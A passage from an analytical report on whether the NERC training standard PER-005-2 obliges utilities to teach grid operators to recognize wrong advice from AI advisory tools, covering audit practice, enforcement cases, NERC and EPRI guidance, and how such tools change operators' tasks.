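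The claim is much stronger if the company's own procedures tell operators to consult the tool. NERC's example requires the operator to carry out "the correct procedure for the circumstances", and the Department of Energy has analysts take the steps of a task from operating procedures and equipment manuals. If step four of the overload procedure is to open the ranked list and choose from it, then choosing from the list is a step of the task, and a company would find it hard to explain why its analysis skipped that step and covered the others. The claim is weaker for a program on a side screen that operators may consult or ignore. It could still hold if a crew comes to rely on an optional tool every day, because the 1994 handbook also tells analysts to use what they learn from watching people do the job.

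A company also has a practical reason to resist the claim. If adopting the tool modifies a listed task, R3 requires the company to verify within six months that every operator can perform the modified task.

A company that denies that the tool is part of the overload task must still train its operators under R1 to relieve the overload by other means, so it couldn't teach them only to pick from the ranked list. Whether or not the tool counts as part of the task, then, the company must give operators practice for losing it, unless it defines the task as one done with a working tool. That definition would be hard to defend, because the program can crash during an emergency. The duty to teach operators to recognize wrong advice is less certain. Unless an evaluation has already identified the need, that duty depends on whether the company counts the tool as part of the task.

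## The case that the standard leaves that training to each utility

Under the opposing reading, PER-005-2 requires a company to have a method, a task list, training based on the list and a yearly evaluation, but lets the company decide what to put in them. Teaching operators how an advisory tool fails is a good use of that freedom, and a company that leaves it out may be making a mistake but hasn't broken the rule.

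NERC's petition and draft audit worksheet do not discuss advisory tools, so this argument, like the argument for a duty, is a reconstruction. It relies on the standard's wording and on how regulators enforce it.

### What the text leaves to the company

The six requirements do not name any tool that operators consult or any way such a tool can fail. Under R1, each company lists its tasks using its own "defined and documented methodology". It then prepares and delivers training "according to its training program", which it also writes. According to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014), each company may decide how to apply the principles of a systematic approach to training.

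That discretion has a limit. NERC also wrote in the petition that R1 requires a company to list all the reliability-related tasks its operators perform in real time, so a company couldn't leave out overload relief because it is hard to teach. But consulting a ranked list of remedies is not obviously a task in itself. A company can list "relieve an overload" without mentioning the software operators use to do it.

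The yearly review gives a company similar discretion. The company must "review, and update if necessary" its task list. If it installs an advisory tool in March, it can review the list in November, conclude that its operators still perform the same tasks, and change nothing. An auditor could argue that an update was necessary, but he would have to show that the tool had changed a task, and R1 doesn't specify what counts as a change.

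R4 mandates specific training technologies but does not require training on IROLs, as NERC explains in its rationale for the requirement. A company may need simulation technology because it controls a facility with an IROL, yet R4 doesn't oblige it to teach its operators about IROLs. If NERC left the subject of training open in R4, it is hard to believe that it settled a much narrower subject in R1 without mentioning it.

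The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended training on "abnormal automation system activity", and FERC repeated the phrase in 2010. It would fit wrong advice from a machine-learning program well, but NERC left it out of both versions of PER-005.

FERC has read a duty to provide continual training into R1, though R1 does not state one, so the standard's silence on automation training is weaker evidence that it leaves that training to each utility. But the continual-training duty came from an earlier mandatory standard, while training on automation was only ever a recommendation.

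### How the penalty table grades violations of R1

NERC's penalty table for R1 has seven entries, and most of them concern missing steps.

| Grade | What the company failed to do |
|---|---|
| Lower | No entries |
| Moderate | Review its task list each calendar year, or update it if necessary |
| Moderate | Evaluate its training program each calendar year |
| Moderate | Implement the changes it identified |
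| High | Use a systematic approach |
| High | Base its training materials on the task list |
| Severe | Create a task list |
| Severe | Deliver training based on the list |

An auditor can establish most of these violations from dates and documents. A course that omits how an advisory tool can fail does not clearly match any of them. The closest is failing to use a systematic approach, which has no partial levels, whereas R3 has percentage bands for companies that verify only some of their operators. To find a violation, the auditor would have to conclude from a single missing subject that a company with a method, a list, a course and an evaluation had not used a systematic approach.

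NERC describes the table as guidance on how it will enforce the requirements, so the lack of a suitable grade doesn't prove that the omission is lawful. But the lack of a grade makes a penalty harder to justify.

### What auditors check

NERC's auditors use a worksheet for each standard. The January 2014 *Draft Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* for PER-005-2 lists the evidence to request and the checks to make. It adds no requirements, and auditors using it must judge compliance by the language of the standard.

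Suppose an auditor visits a company whose operators relieve overloads with the help of a tool that ranks possible remedies. Under R1, he checks that the company has a documented method, used it to produce its task list, and reviewed the list every calendar year. He reads a sample of the training materials to see whether they support the list. He picks some operators from the organization chart and looks for their names in the attendance logs. Finally, he checks that the training materials include the changes the yearly evaluation called for. The company can pass all of these checks if its task list includes overload relief and its operators attended a course with a lesson on the overload procedure, even if neither the list nor the lesson mentions the tool.

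Under the worksheet, auditors also should not hold a company to ADDIE or any other specific model. They check whether the program as a whole assesses training needs, delivers the training and evaluates it. Depending on the risk to the grid, they may examine every operator's training records or leave R1 out of the audit.

NERC's *Draft Reliability Standard Compliance Guidance for PER-005-2* (2013) instructs the auditor to determine whether the company's approach identified the skills and knowledge that operators need for their real-time tasks. An auditor who wanted to ask about the tool could reasonably ask why judging a ranked list is not among those skills. But once the company produced its analysis, the auditor could no longer claim that none had been done and would have to dispute its quality.

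The worksheet's instructions on R3 also let the auditor use his own knowledge of a company's history and operations to find out whether it has added tasks, so he doesn't have to wait for the company to bring up its new software. The worksheet says that rewording a task doesn't modify it if the performance and knowledge requirements stay the same. By implication, a change that affects what operators need to know might count as a modification.

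The Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the province's grid and audits the other companies there, issued a much newer worksheet in April 2026, the *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*. Alberta gives companies even more freedom on paper, because each company first writes its own definition of a reliability-related task. Auditors verify that the company created this definition, a method and a list, and that it has plans for initial and continuing training. Apart from simulation technology, the checks do not mention software. AESO reserves the right to use other methods and ask for more evidence, so an auditor could still raise the subject on his own initiative.

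### What regulators have penalized

White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* on PER-005-1, the law firm's summaries of published violations, include a case against Rochester Public Utilities in Minnesota. The utility received a $10,000 penalty for a violation that lasted from April 2013 to November 2017. In its favor, reports indicated that its operators had some competence at the tasks in question and had routinely done their work without a reportable event. Another case against DTE Electric fell under R2 of PER-005-1, the requirement to verify operators' abilities.

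The best precedent for penalizing a gap in training content comes from the older standard, PER-002-0. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describe a settlement with American Electric Power (AEP), whose training program did not cover how to relieve actual thermal overloads, in which equipment carries more power than it can safely bear. The program also taught operators that load shedding, or deliberately cutting off customers, was a viable option in contingencies, but not that they were required to use it. AEP's operators held NERC certificates and had received training, including some on load shedding. The Regional Entity still found a moderate risk to the grid, citing the uncertainty those operators had shown during a real event. The violation lasted from June 2010 to October 2012, and AEP admitted the facts.

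The AEP case weighs against the view that training content is entirely up to the company. AEP had a training program, and the regulator found a violation because of what the program left out. Two differences limit the case's value as a precedent. First, PER-002-0 required companies to staff their control rooms with adequately trained operators, so it tested the result, while R1 of PER-005-2 mainly tests how a company develops its training. Second, AEP left out part of a central task, whereas a company that ignores an advisory tool leaves out the weaknesses of a tool for performing a task. Still, if a regulator does penalize a company for leaving an advisory tool out of its training, the most persuasive evidence will probably again come from a real event, one in which operators followed bad advice.

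None of the three cases is known to involve training on a software tool. They are too few to establish that no company has been penalized over such training, but they give a company little reason to expect a penalty.

### The staff who maintain control room software

PER-005-2 also leaves out many of the people who know the software best. In 2007 FERC recognized that EMS support staff could affect reliability because they keep programs such as contingency analysis and alarm processing running, supply those programs with current data and make sure the results are usable. It told NERC to consider whether these staff needed mandatory training.

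The review behind the exclusion used a database of reportable events dating back to October 2010. By May 2013 the database held more than 263 events, and NERC's analysts had coded the causes of 208. They found 44 in which human error or lack of training was a possible factor, then narrowed these to the 10 events mentioned earlier. Six of the 10 involved a loss of control room software, and only two of those six involved a lack of training. The analysts concluded that EMS support staff should receive training, but that the evidence did not justify requiring it under PER-005.

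Two events out of 208 is about 1 percent, which seems to support the exclusion, but the loss of control room software accounted for most of the cases in which the analysts had confirmed human error or poor training. The numbers are also small enough that a few more events could have changed these proportions. FERC told NERC to reassess the exclusion if later events called for it, but set no deadline and no number of events that would require a new review. NERC had said it would continue to assess the need. Whatever NERC has concluded since, EMS support staff remain outside the standard, because PER-005-2 is still in force and covers the same people as in 2014.

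The exclusion has limited weight in the dispute over operators. It shows that NERC considered trouble with control room software and decided against a new training requirement for the people who maintain it. A company can't infer from this that operators, who act on the software's output, need no training on its faults. One could even argue that they do need it, since they are more exposed to bad output when the rule doesn't require training for the staff who are supposed to prevent it.

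### Whether R5 covers the people who maintain an advisory tool

Somebody has to retrain a machine-learning tool on new data, check its inputs and decide when a new version is ready for the control room. R5 covers these people only if they are Operations Support Personnel, meaning they handle near-term outages, or determine operating limits or nomograms (charts of which combinations of conditions are safe), in direct support of real-time operations.

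A data scientist who only retrains the tool does none of these things and is in much the same position as the EMS support staff. An engineer who uses the tool to assess tomorrow's outages falls under R5, as he would if he used a spreadsheet instead.

The difficult case is a tool that calculates system operating limits (SOLs). If an engineer reviews the results and sets the limit, the engineer is determining an SOL and R5 applies. If the company adopts the results without review, the person who maintains the model arguably determines the limit, since nobody else does. FERC leaves decisions about who is covered to the company's reasonable discretion and suggests consulting the Regional Entity or NERC when in doubt. An outside vendor has no obligations under the standard, which applies only to the five kinds of grid company.

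Even the people R5 covers must learn only how their work affects the operators' tasks, not how to perform them, and the draft worksheet limits auditors accordingly. Training on those effects would still be useful to a data scientist. He would learn, for example, that if his training data contain few hours with a large transformer out of service, operators may receive a bad ranking during such an outage, when they most need help. PER-005-2 doesn't require the person most likely to know where the tool is unreliable to learn how operators use it, or to warn the people who write their course.

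### Replies to the argument for a duty

Defenders of company discretion can accept that R1 requires an analysis of the skills and knowledge each task needs, but they deny that the analysis must reach a particular depth. The Department of Energy's sample form has a space for tools and equipment, but FERC refused in 2010 to make the Department's handbook mandatory, so a company does not violate R1 merely by leaving that space blank.

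The case is stronger against the claim that using the tool is part of the task, because R1 lets companies describe their own tasks and NERC's example describes overload relief by its procedure and result. This argument works well if operators are free to ignore the tool, but fails if the company's own procedure requires them to use it.

Even if the tool is part of the task, the company can still conclude that operators don't need training on the tool's errors, because those who understand power flows and can check a proposed remedy in the EMS already know enough to catch bad advice. That judgment may be wrong, but R1 leaves it to the company in the first instance. However, the company can't claim to have made that judgment if its files contain no sign that anyone considered the tool. Alberta's worksheet makes a similar point about support staff under R5, where undocumented methods may suggest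 that the company did not use a systematic approach.

The argument for a duty also depends on the link between the analysis and the course. The defender can point out that R1 ties the materials to the task list and does not mention a list of skills, so a lesson on relieving overloads supports the overload task whether or not it covers the tool. However, the right lesson title is not enough. Under NERC's guidelines, a systematic approach should determine whether the learner can perform the task acceptably, and an operator who regularly follows the tool's bad advice can't do so.

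A utility must make the changes it identifies in its yearly training evaluation, but it may identify none. Anyone making this case must concede that the utility loses this freedom once it has written down that its operators need to learn about wrong advice from an advisory tool.

### Where the two readings part

Under both readings, a company must analyze its tasks, base its training on them and correct the training every year. It must train operators to recognize the tool's wrong advice if its own analysis or evaluation calls for it. Operators must also be able to perform the tasks on the company's task list, so a company that taught them only to pick from a ranked list of options would have trouble defending its course after the tool crashed.

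The two sides disagree about a company that has analyzed a task by a documented method but never considered whether the tool its operators use for that task might be wrong. Those who find a duty in R1 would say the analysis missed a necessary skill, so the approach was not systematic and an auditor may find a violation. Those who leave the matter to the company would say an auditor may check whether the company followed its method but may not substitute his own description of the task. The NERC and Alberta worksheets mostly direct auditors to that narrower check, and the AEP settlement is the closest precedent for going further.

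## The case for voluntary guidance and accreditation

A training manager can accept either reading of R1 and still doubt that a reliability standard is the best way to teach operators about advisory tools. On this view, good training comes from practical guidance, which specialists can revise as the tools change, and from outside reviewers who can recognize a good program. Whether R1 requires a lesson on wrong advice from the tools matters less, because a company that writes the lesson only to satisfy an auditor will probably write a poor one.

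The slow pace of standards supports the case for voluntary guidance. FERC told NERC in 2007 to extend the training rules to local control centers, and the extension took effect in 2016. A machine-learning tool can go through many versions in nine years. Auditors must also be able to check compliance with a standard, whereas guidance can address questions of judgment, such as how far an operator should trust a tool's ranked list during an unusual outage.

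NERC has already chosen guidance as one of its responses to AI. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the Department of Energy in April 2024, mentions work with the industry on guidance for deploying such technologies. A white paper on AI in real-time operations followed that year. NERC has not argued that guidance makes a binding duty unnecessary. PJM came closer to that position in 2014, when it told FERC that accreditation would suit training better than a prescriptive standard.

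### NERC's advice on training

NERC's white paper (Revision 1, November 2024) is for decisionmakers, regulators and the people who use the tools. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, the paper offers questions to ask about a tool before and after installing it. It does not address whether control rooms should use AI, because NERC's survey and interviews showed that some already did. The discussion is limited to narrow AI, meaning programs that work only in the domain they were trained for. For example, a program trained to predict solar output can't predict wind output.

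NERC was more worried about how people and tools would work together than about the technology itself. It pointed out that advanced new systems have often failed at first because developers and buyers paid too little attention to users. It wanted operators to be able to question a tool's accuracy, and it rejected designs that treat people as a hazard to work around.

The advice on training starts from a difference between machine learning and older software. Operators come to trust a program by watching it work, which is reasonable for an ordinary program because it behaves the same way until somebody installs a new version. But some machine-learning tools update themselves from new data, and NERC warned that their past reliability may not hold. A tool that ranked remedies for an overloaded line well in April may rank them differently in September, with no announcement and no visible change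 on the screen. An operator's training from April would then no longer quite match how the tool works.

NERC also warned that a tool may reach its answers in unexpected ways. Suppose that raising output at one power plant has usually coincided with relief on the overloaded line, but only because the plant tends to run when demand is low. The tool could learn to rank that plant first. Its advice would look sensible on most days but fail on a hot afternoon, when demand is high. An experienced colleague who gave the same advice could explain his reasons, and the operator could judge whether they applied that afternoon, but the operator can't assume that the tool's advice rests on any such reasons.

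To address both problems, NERC says operators should "trust but verify" and review the tool's output over time. These are different skills. To verify one recommendation, an operator might test the proposed change in the EMS before calling the power plant. That can catch a bad remedy during the transformer outage described earlier, but it won't reveal a slow decline in the tool's performance. Suppose the tool's top choice worked in 48 of 50 cases in spring and 41 of 50 in summer. An operator who saw five of the summer cases would on average have seen one failure, which he could easily put down to chance. To detect the decline, someone has to collect and compare the cases from every shift. A training program that follows NERC's advice would teach operators to log what the tool recommended and what happened next, and would assign someone to review the log.

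Operators need time to verify a tool's advice, and a company can easily use up the time the tool saves. NERC has similarly written that AI tools will free operators' attention only if companies don't fill it with more task-switching and distractions. An operator who has taken on two extra duties because the tool made overloads easier to handle may not check its advice, even after learning how.

The white paper's last piece of advice is that operators who work with these tools need wider knowledge of the system. This is at odds with NERC's comments to the Department of Energy seven months earlier, in which it suggested that AI could ease the shortage of skilled workers because analytical tools would let less experienced operators do the tasks of senior ones. The two statements are compatible if the junior operator handles the routine cases and someone else catches the errors, but there may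 be no one else in the control room at three in the morning. A company that hired on the basis of the 2024 comments and taught its new operators only how to use the screen would leave out the knowledge that the white paper calls for.

The white paper deserves more weight on this point than NERC's comments. It dealt directly with control rooms and the human factors in them, while NERC's comments were explicitly about the benefits of AI. NERC also called its views on operational uses preliminary, and it based its list of applications on publicly available material, some of it AI-generated.

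None of this advice appears in PER-005-2, but it is more useful to trainers than anything in R1 because it gives them subjects for a course. The white paper also covers simulator practice.

### The survey of 47 people

In the white paper, NERC also reported an anonymized survey with 47 responses, supplemented by interviews. According to the American Public Power Association, the respondents were industry decisionmakers, and NERC intended their responses as a snapshot of the uses and concerns companies were considering.

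In the two answers that bear on training, 53 percent of respondents agreed that they would know when a tool was wrong, and 28 percent agreed that they would not know what to do if it failed (25 and 13 people, if everyone answered both questions). Those who didn't agree may have been unsure, so the figures don't mean that 47 percent expected to miss a wrong answer or that 72 percent knew what to do. "Failed" is also ambiguous, since some respondents may have pictured a blank screen and others a bad recommendation.

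Even a random sample of 47 would have a wide margin of error. At the 95 percent confidence level, the 53 percent figure would correspond to a range of about 39 to 67 percent of the whole group, and the 28 percent figure to a range of about 15 to 40 percent. These ranges assume random sampling, but people chose whether to respond, and those with a strong interest in AI, whether enthusiastic or worried, were probably more likely to do so.

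The survey's main problem is that it asked people to judge their own ability, and a larger sample would not fix that. An operator remembers the bad recommendations he caught. If he followed a bad one that looked normal and the line's loading came down anyway, he has no reason to remember it as a mistake. He can honestly report that he always notices when the tool is wrong, and so can a colleague who really does. To tell them apart, a trainer would have to give both a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and count how many wrong ones and how many good ones each rejected. Decisionmakers who don't work shifts are even less likely to know, since some of them were presumably guessing about other people.

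The 28 percent figure is the more useful of the two, though it is also self-reported. People have little to gain by admitting that they wouldn't know what to do, so the admission is easier to believe than a claim of competence. A utility could also ask its own operators the same question in its yearly evaluation under R1. If more than a quarter said they wouldn't know what to do, the utility would have good reason to change the course.

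### PJM's proposal to accredit training programs

Guidance does not determine who will check that companies follow it. PJM's 2014 proposal would have given that job to an industry-run accreditation program whose parameters FERC would oversee. PJM did not ask FERC to reject PER-005-2. FERC accepted PJM's comments although they were filed six days late.

PJM complained that the standard makes companies and auditors concentrate on the wrong things: individual employees, their training and performance records, separate pieces of training content and "other administrative documentation". Accreditation would shift attention to "the training program itself, and associated controls". PJM asked FERC to confirm that a company could comply with the standard in this way.

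Accreditation is attractive for advisory tools because an accreditor could judge the quality of training, whereas NERC's auditors mostly check that a company followed its own method. A team of experienced trainers could sit in on a simulator session, plant a wrong recommendation in the tool's list and see whether the crew caught it. If nobody did, the team could withhold accreditation until the company improved the course, without having to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

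But PJM's version might have missed the problem, because PJM wanted to put less emphasis on course content and operPerformance records. A course with no lesson on wrong advice has a gap in its content, and the effects would appear in those records. A company can have sound controls, such as a committee that approves every course and a procedure for revising it, and still never consider that its tool might be wrong. An accreditor would find the gap only if the criteria included a check for it, and somebody would have to write those criteria. FERC's order doesn't name an accrediting body or describe any criteria.

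FERC partly agreed with PJM. It said that PER-005-2 does not currently rule out accreditation as an alternative means of compliance, provided that the program meets all of the standard's requirements. For a fundamentally different approach that did not meet them, NERC would have to revise the standard or develop a new one, and someone would have to show that the result satisfied the Federal Power Act.

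For PJM's purposes, FERC's answer was close to a refusal. A company with an accredited program would still need its task list, attendance records and yearly evaluation, so accreditation would only add work. For training on advisory tools, however, the answer is good enough, because the aim there is to add a competent review to the existing audits. The six requirements are the same as in 2014, and FERC's answer does not prevent the industry from setting up such a review now. But companies lack a reason to pay for it when it would not excuse them from an audit.

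### What SAFERai.power covers

On August 6, 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, announced the largest voluntary effort now under way, an initiative to assess the risks of AI in utility operations. The American Public Power Association lists 28 founding members, including NERC, PJM, technology companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, and Ameren, the utility that defended the 32-hour minimum. T&D World reported that Ann Rendahl, president of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, thought such efforts could help establish best practices.

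On its *SAFERai.power* website, EPRI promises a risk framework, templates for documenting a tool's risks and an open-source assessment toolkit. Members commit for two years, pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year depending on their size, and contribute about 80 hours of specialists' time. EPRI plans to publish version 1.0 of the framework between the 13th and 18th months and to release the full toolkit in 2028.

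EPRI does not list a course, curriculum or standard for training operators among the initiative's products. It mentions training only as one item in the evidence a utility should assemble about its own use of a tool, alongside permissions, procedures and monitoring. This evidence is separate from the vendor's because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular control room. A utility that uses the templates would have to document something about training, but EPRI has not yet published how much would be enough, or whether the training must cover wrong advice from the tool as well as loss of the tool.

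Advisory tools are also at the low end of EPRI's scale of autonomy, which runs from advisory systems through supervised action to exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards become stronger with both autonomy and the consequences of an error, so a tool that ranks remedies for overloads should get more scrutiny than one that drafts shift reports. Still, a scale based on what software may do by itself can understate the risk of a tool that has no authority to act but whose advice operators nearly always take.

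The initiative could help trainers indirectly. Its framework is to include failure modes, and each important tool is to have a risk file that records its limitations, test results, incidents and the events that should trigger a new assessment. EPRI notes that a tool's performance can drift as weather, load patterns and grid layout change. A vendor who filled in the file honestly might write that the training data contain few hours with a certain transformer out of service. An instructor, who at present may have no way to learn of such a gap, could then build an exercise around that outage and see who follows the tool's bad ranking.

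### Whether companies follow advice that nobody audits

The obvious objection is that a busy company may ignore advice if it faces no penalty for doing so. NERC's policies were still voluntary when the task force on the 2003 blackout found inadequate emergency training at some companies. That is only one episode, and binding rules have not prevented gaps either, since AEP's lessons on overloads were incomplete while PER-002-0 was enforceable. But AEP's regulator could penalize the company and insist on changes, and nobody can do that to a company that ignores the white paper.

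Utilities have plenty of advice to follow. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power-system specialists, finished a technical brochure on machine learning in grid operations in mid-2024, after more than two years of work. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) gives utilities five steps for choosing suitable uses for AI and checking that they are ready for them. A utility may stop after the first phase, which covers the opportunities and main risks but leaves out most of the implementation planning. These publications show that specialists are willing to write guidance, but not how many control rooms use it.

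Evidence of uptake is thin. The Regional Entities are one place to look for it, since they both audit and teach the companies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a March talk for the Texas Reliability Entity, Dziho (2026) described AI as a moderate risk in the region and recommended four ways to reduce it: good data governance, transparent models with human review of their recommendations, cybersecurity, and fitting AI into existing NERC frameworks. Operator training was not among them. The slides don't mention NERC's white paper, which was then 16 months old, or PER-005-2, which is arguably one of the existing frameworks. A single introductory talk is weak evidence about the industry, although one would expect the white paper to come up at such an event.

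One of Dziho's examples shows why human reviewers need training. He trained a model to predict which points on a small test network were at risk of voltage problems, then tried it on 45 of them. The model flagged 18 points, of which 16 were at risk, and missed five others that were also at risk. An operator who carefully reviewed every flag could have caught the two false alarms, but would have needed to know where else to look to find the five misses. Dziho presented the model as a proof of concept with known limitations, and the Texas Reliability Entity does not run it.

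No known public survey counts the utilities that teach System Operators to recognize wrong advice from an advisory tool. NEETRAC (2026), a research center on electric power equipment, reported on an April 2025 survey of seven utilities and five manufacturers that covered AI skills and training. But that survey concerned staff in general, and it too relied on self-reports.

State regulators have not provided an incentive so far. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that as of August no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations. Only Arizona had opened a formal examination, and it asked utilities about forecasting, procurement and planning.

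The membership of SAFERai.power is the best sign that companies will put money and staff time into voluntary work on AI risk. A large utility pays $80,000 over two years and lends its specialists for 80 hours. But members are paying for a way to decide whether a tool is ready for use. A utility can complete that assessment, approve the tool and still give its operators only an hour's demonstration.

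Voluntary guidance can still lead to a binding duty under PER-005-2, and the duty is clearest for the companies that take the guidance most seriously. If a utility learns from a risk file that its tool ranks remedies badly during certain outages, and concludes in its yearly evaluation that the overload course should cover this, R1 requires it to change the course.

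## Whether an advisory tool changes the operator's task

PER-005-2 ties its duties to tasks, so a company that installs an advisory tool has no new obligation under R1 or R3 unless the tool adds or modifies a task, or the yearly evaluation shows that the training must change. The two readings of the standard first differ over whether the tool changes the task. Those who find a duty in R1 think the operator is doing different work, while those who leave the matter to the company think the operator is doing the same task with better equipment.

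The standard doesn't define a modified task, and NERC gives two starting points for the six months a company has to verify its operators again. Under R3, the period starts with "a modification or addition" of a task. In the penalty table, it starts with a modification of the task list. If the work changes in March but nobody edits the list, a company that doesn't verify its operators again within six months may be in breach under R3 but not under the table. R3 should prevail because it is binding and the table is only guidance. But an auditor who works from the list will find no March change from which to count the six months.

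### How a company builds its list

PJM (2025) provides a detailed public example in Manual 40, its training and certification manual, which sets out a method for the utilities in its region. PJM also publishes the resulting task list for staff at those utilities' local control centers. These staff fall under R2, which has the same wording on task lists as R1.

A subcommittee of trainers from PJM and the utilities reviews PJM's operating manuals and other material, picks out the tasks that support reliability and groups them by job. A task counts as reliability-related if omitting it or doing it badly could affect the grid's reliability. A utility can propose extra tasks, and it decides with PJM and the subcommittee whether they meet that test.

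The trainers write each broad task as a condition, an action and a criterion. The tasks should not overlap and should together cover the whole job. Under each task, the trainers list the supporting skills and knowledge, along with "company-specific" tasks, which most utilities perform with their own tools and processes. PJM's *Transmission Owner Reliability Related Task List* contains 14 broad tasks, 45 supporting objectives and nine company-specific tasks.

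Task 5 is closest to the overload example. The operator must keep a monitored facility's loading within limits, both now and after a possible equipment failure, and take corrective action as PJM directs. One company-specific task under Task 5 requires operators to explain how to use their company's security analysis, the software that tests for such failures, and evaluate its results. Task 13 requires them to judge whether the data in their control systems are sound and resolve any inconsistencies.

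These entries weaken the argument that a tool is not part of the task. Trainers have already included software in reliability-related tasks, and in Task 13 they made recognizing bad data a separate task. They could add an advisory tool to the list without changing its format.

Trainers also rate tasks to decide how much training each one needs. In the 1994 handbook on NERC's reference list, the Department of Energy (DOE) has workers rate how often they do a task, how serious it is to do it improperly and how hard it is to do properly. PJM did a similar analysis in 2024, using a survey from its annual seminar and data from its certification program. Curley and Hoke (2024) reported in *Transmission Owner Operator Annual Task Training for 2025* that the analysis left the task list unchanged but changed how often operators should train on some tasks. PJM moved several tasks, including 5 and 13,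 to yearly training. A company can therefore give a task more training without deciding that the task has changed.

The difficulty rating could mislead trainers once workers use an advisory tool, because they will rate the task as they do it with the tool. If the tool makes overloads easy to relieve, the rating falls and the task may get less training, even though it is still just as hard when the tool gives wrong advice. Trainers could avoid this by asking for two ratings, one with the tool and one without.

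The yearly review tends to leave a task list unchanged. PJM recorded 11 reviews of its list between August 2016 and June 2026, and six found nothing to revise. Only the latest added a task, on how a utility carries out a new emergency procedure for backup generators. PJM (2026) traced that change to a revision of its emergency operations manual. Manual revisions work well as a prompt for adding new procedures, but a utility that installs its own software doesn't change any PJM manual, so someone has to raise it. Utilities can do this because PJM invites their comments on the list.

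Broadly worded tasks can also stay the same when software changes. In *PJM Generation Dispatcher and Transmission Owner Operator Task Lists*, Hoke (2020) proposed deleting an objective for generation dispatchers about submitting a status report. PJM had discontinued the report and moved its data to another system, and Hoke reasoned that two broader tasks already covered the submission. The deletion was reasonable for a reporting duty, where the dispatcher still supplies the same data, but it would be a poor model for a tool that takes over part of a judgment.

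NERC once gave companies more direction on what to look for. Its *System Personnel Training* (2009), the text of PER-005-1, required them to update their task lists every year "to identify new or modified tasks for inclusion in training". PER-005-2 requires them to review the list and update it "if necessary". Neither version defines a modified task, but PER-005-1 made finding such tasks the purpose of the update.

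### One overload handled three ways

NERC doesn't divide its example task, relieving an SOL violation, into steps, so the breakdown below is an illustration. It uses the line from earlier, which has a normal limit of 500 megawatts and is carrying 540. One version of the tool ranks five remedies. A more advanced version drafts a single instruction that the operator can read to the power plants.

| Step without a tool | With a tool that ranks remedies | With a tool that drafts the action |
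|---|---|---|
| Notice that the line is over its limit | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confirm the reading and find out how long the line can carry the load | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Think of possible remedies | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Work out what each remedy would do to the line | Becomes checking | Becomes checking, for one remedy |
| Choose a remedy | Unchanged, but from the tool's list | Becomes checking |
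| Work out the instruction: which plants, how much and by when | Unchanged | Becomes checking |
| Give the instruction and make sure the plants have understood it | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Watch the loading and act again if it stays too high | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| No such step | New: judge whether the tool is reliable in today's conditions | New: the same |
| No such step | New: reject bad advice and start again unaided | New: the same |

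The ranking tool removes one of the eight original steps and turns another into checking. The drafting tool removes the same step and turns three others into checking. Each tool also adds two steps.

Suppose an operator checks a move the tool recommends instead of calculating it, and that moving 100 megawatts of output from plant A to plant B normally lowers the flow on the line by 40 megawatts. Moving 120 megawatts would then lower it by 48, from 540 to 492. During the transformer outage described earlier, each 100 megawatts moved might instead raise the flow by 10. The same move would then raise it by 12 megawatts, to 552, but the tool could still recommend it.

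Without a tool, the operator has to estimate these effects to have a sound basis for choosing a remedy. With either version of the tool, he can skip the estimate and still have a complete, plausible instruction to give. He is also less likely to notice the error in a draft than in a ranked list, because the list shows him alternatives to compare with the top entry.

The task statement fits all three columns. In each, the condition is still a violated limit, the action is still the correct procedure and the criterion is still normal loading. Task 5 on PJM's list also fits all three. Even the company-specific task that mentions security analysis could stay as it is if a utility added a ranking function to that software. Operators would still have to explain how to use the software, although the correct explanation would be different.

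PJM keeps finer detail off the task list for a good reason, which is to keep the list clear enough to organize whole training programs. Some utilities have their own lists with lower-level steps, but they must map these to the common list, which PJM uses for compliance records. Trainers can also write more detailed learning objectives, but PJM intends these "for training development only" and not as a subject of regulation. But an advisory tool mainly affects individual steps, so a compliance record organized by broad task can miss its effects.

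A company with a narrower task on its list, such as "Given an overloaded line, calculate the relief available from each power plant", would have to rewrite or retire that task after installing the ranking tool. Two companies could therefore install the same tool, see the same change in their operators' work and reach opposite conclusions about R3 because one divides the work into more, narrower tasks. That difference is hard to justify as a way of protecting the grid, and it gives companies a reason to prefer vague tasks.

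### A scale of automation

EPRI's scale of autonomy can't distinguish the two versions of the tool, because both are advisory. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a finer scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided work into four functions that a machine can take over to different degrees: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision.

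A ten-level scale describes the automation of decisions and actions. At level 1, the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. From level 7 up, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all.

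A tool that ranks five remedies is at level 3. The drafting tool is at level 4 as long as the operator gives the instruction himself. If he only clicks "approve" and the software sends the instruction to the plants, the tool is at level 5, and he no longer hears a dispatcher question an odd request. Level 6 tools are not advisory in this report's sense, because an operator who is busy with something else may never make a decision.

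Forecasts and alarm summaries analyze information and leave the choice of action to the operator. They can still do harm, for example when a summary omits an important alarm, but deciding what to do remains a visible step that the operator has to perform.

### What is in control rooms now

Forecasting tools have the best public evidence of operational use. ERCOT is the grid operator that manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas. Its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that ERCOT built and put into use. One predicts how much charge the batteries on the system hold, and the other predicts demand from large customers with flexible consumption. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next day and week, and update every hour. The usual forecast is an average of seven models, and a neural network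 adds another forecast for some extreme weather. Staff across ERCOT can open these forecasts in a web-based tool for analyzing market issues, so it is less clear how much System Operators rely on them in real time.

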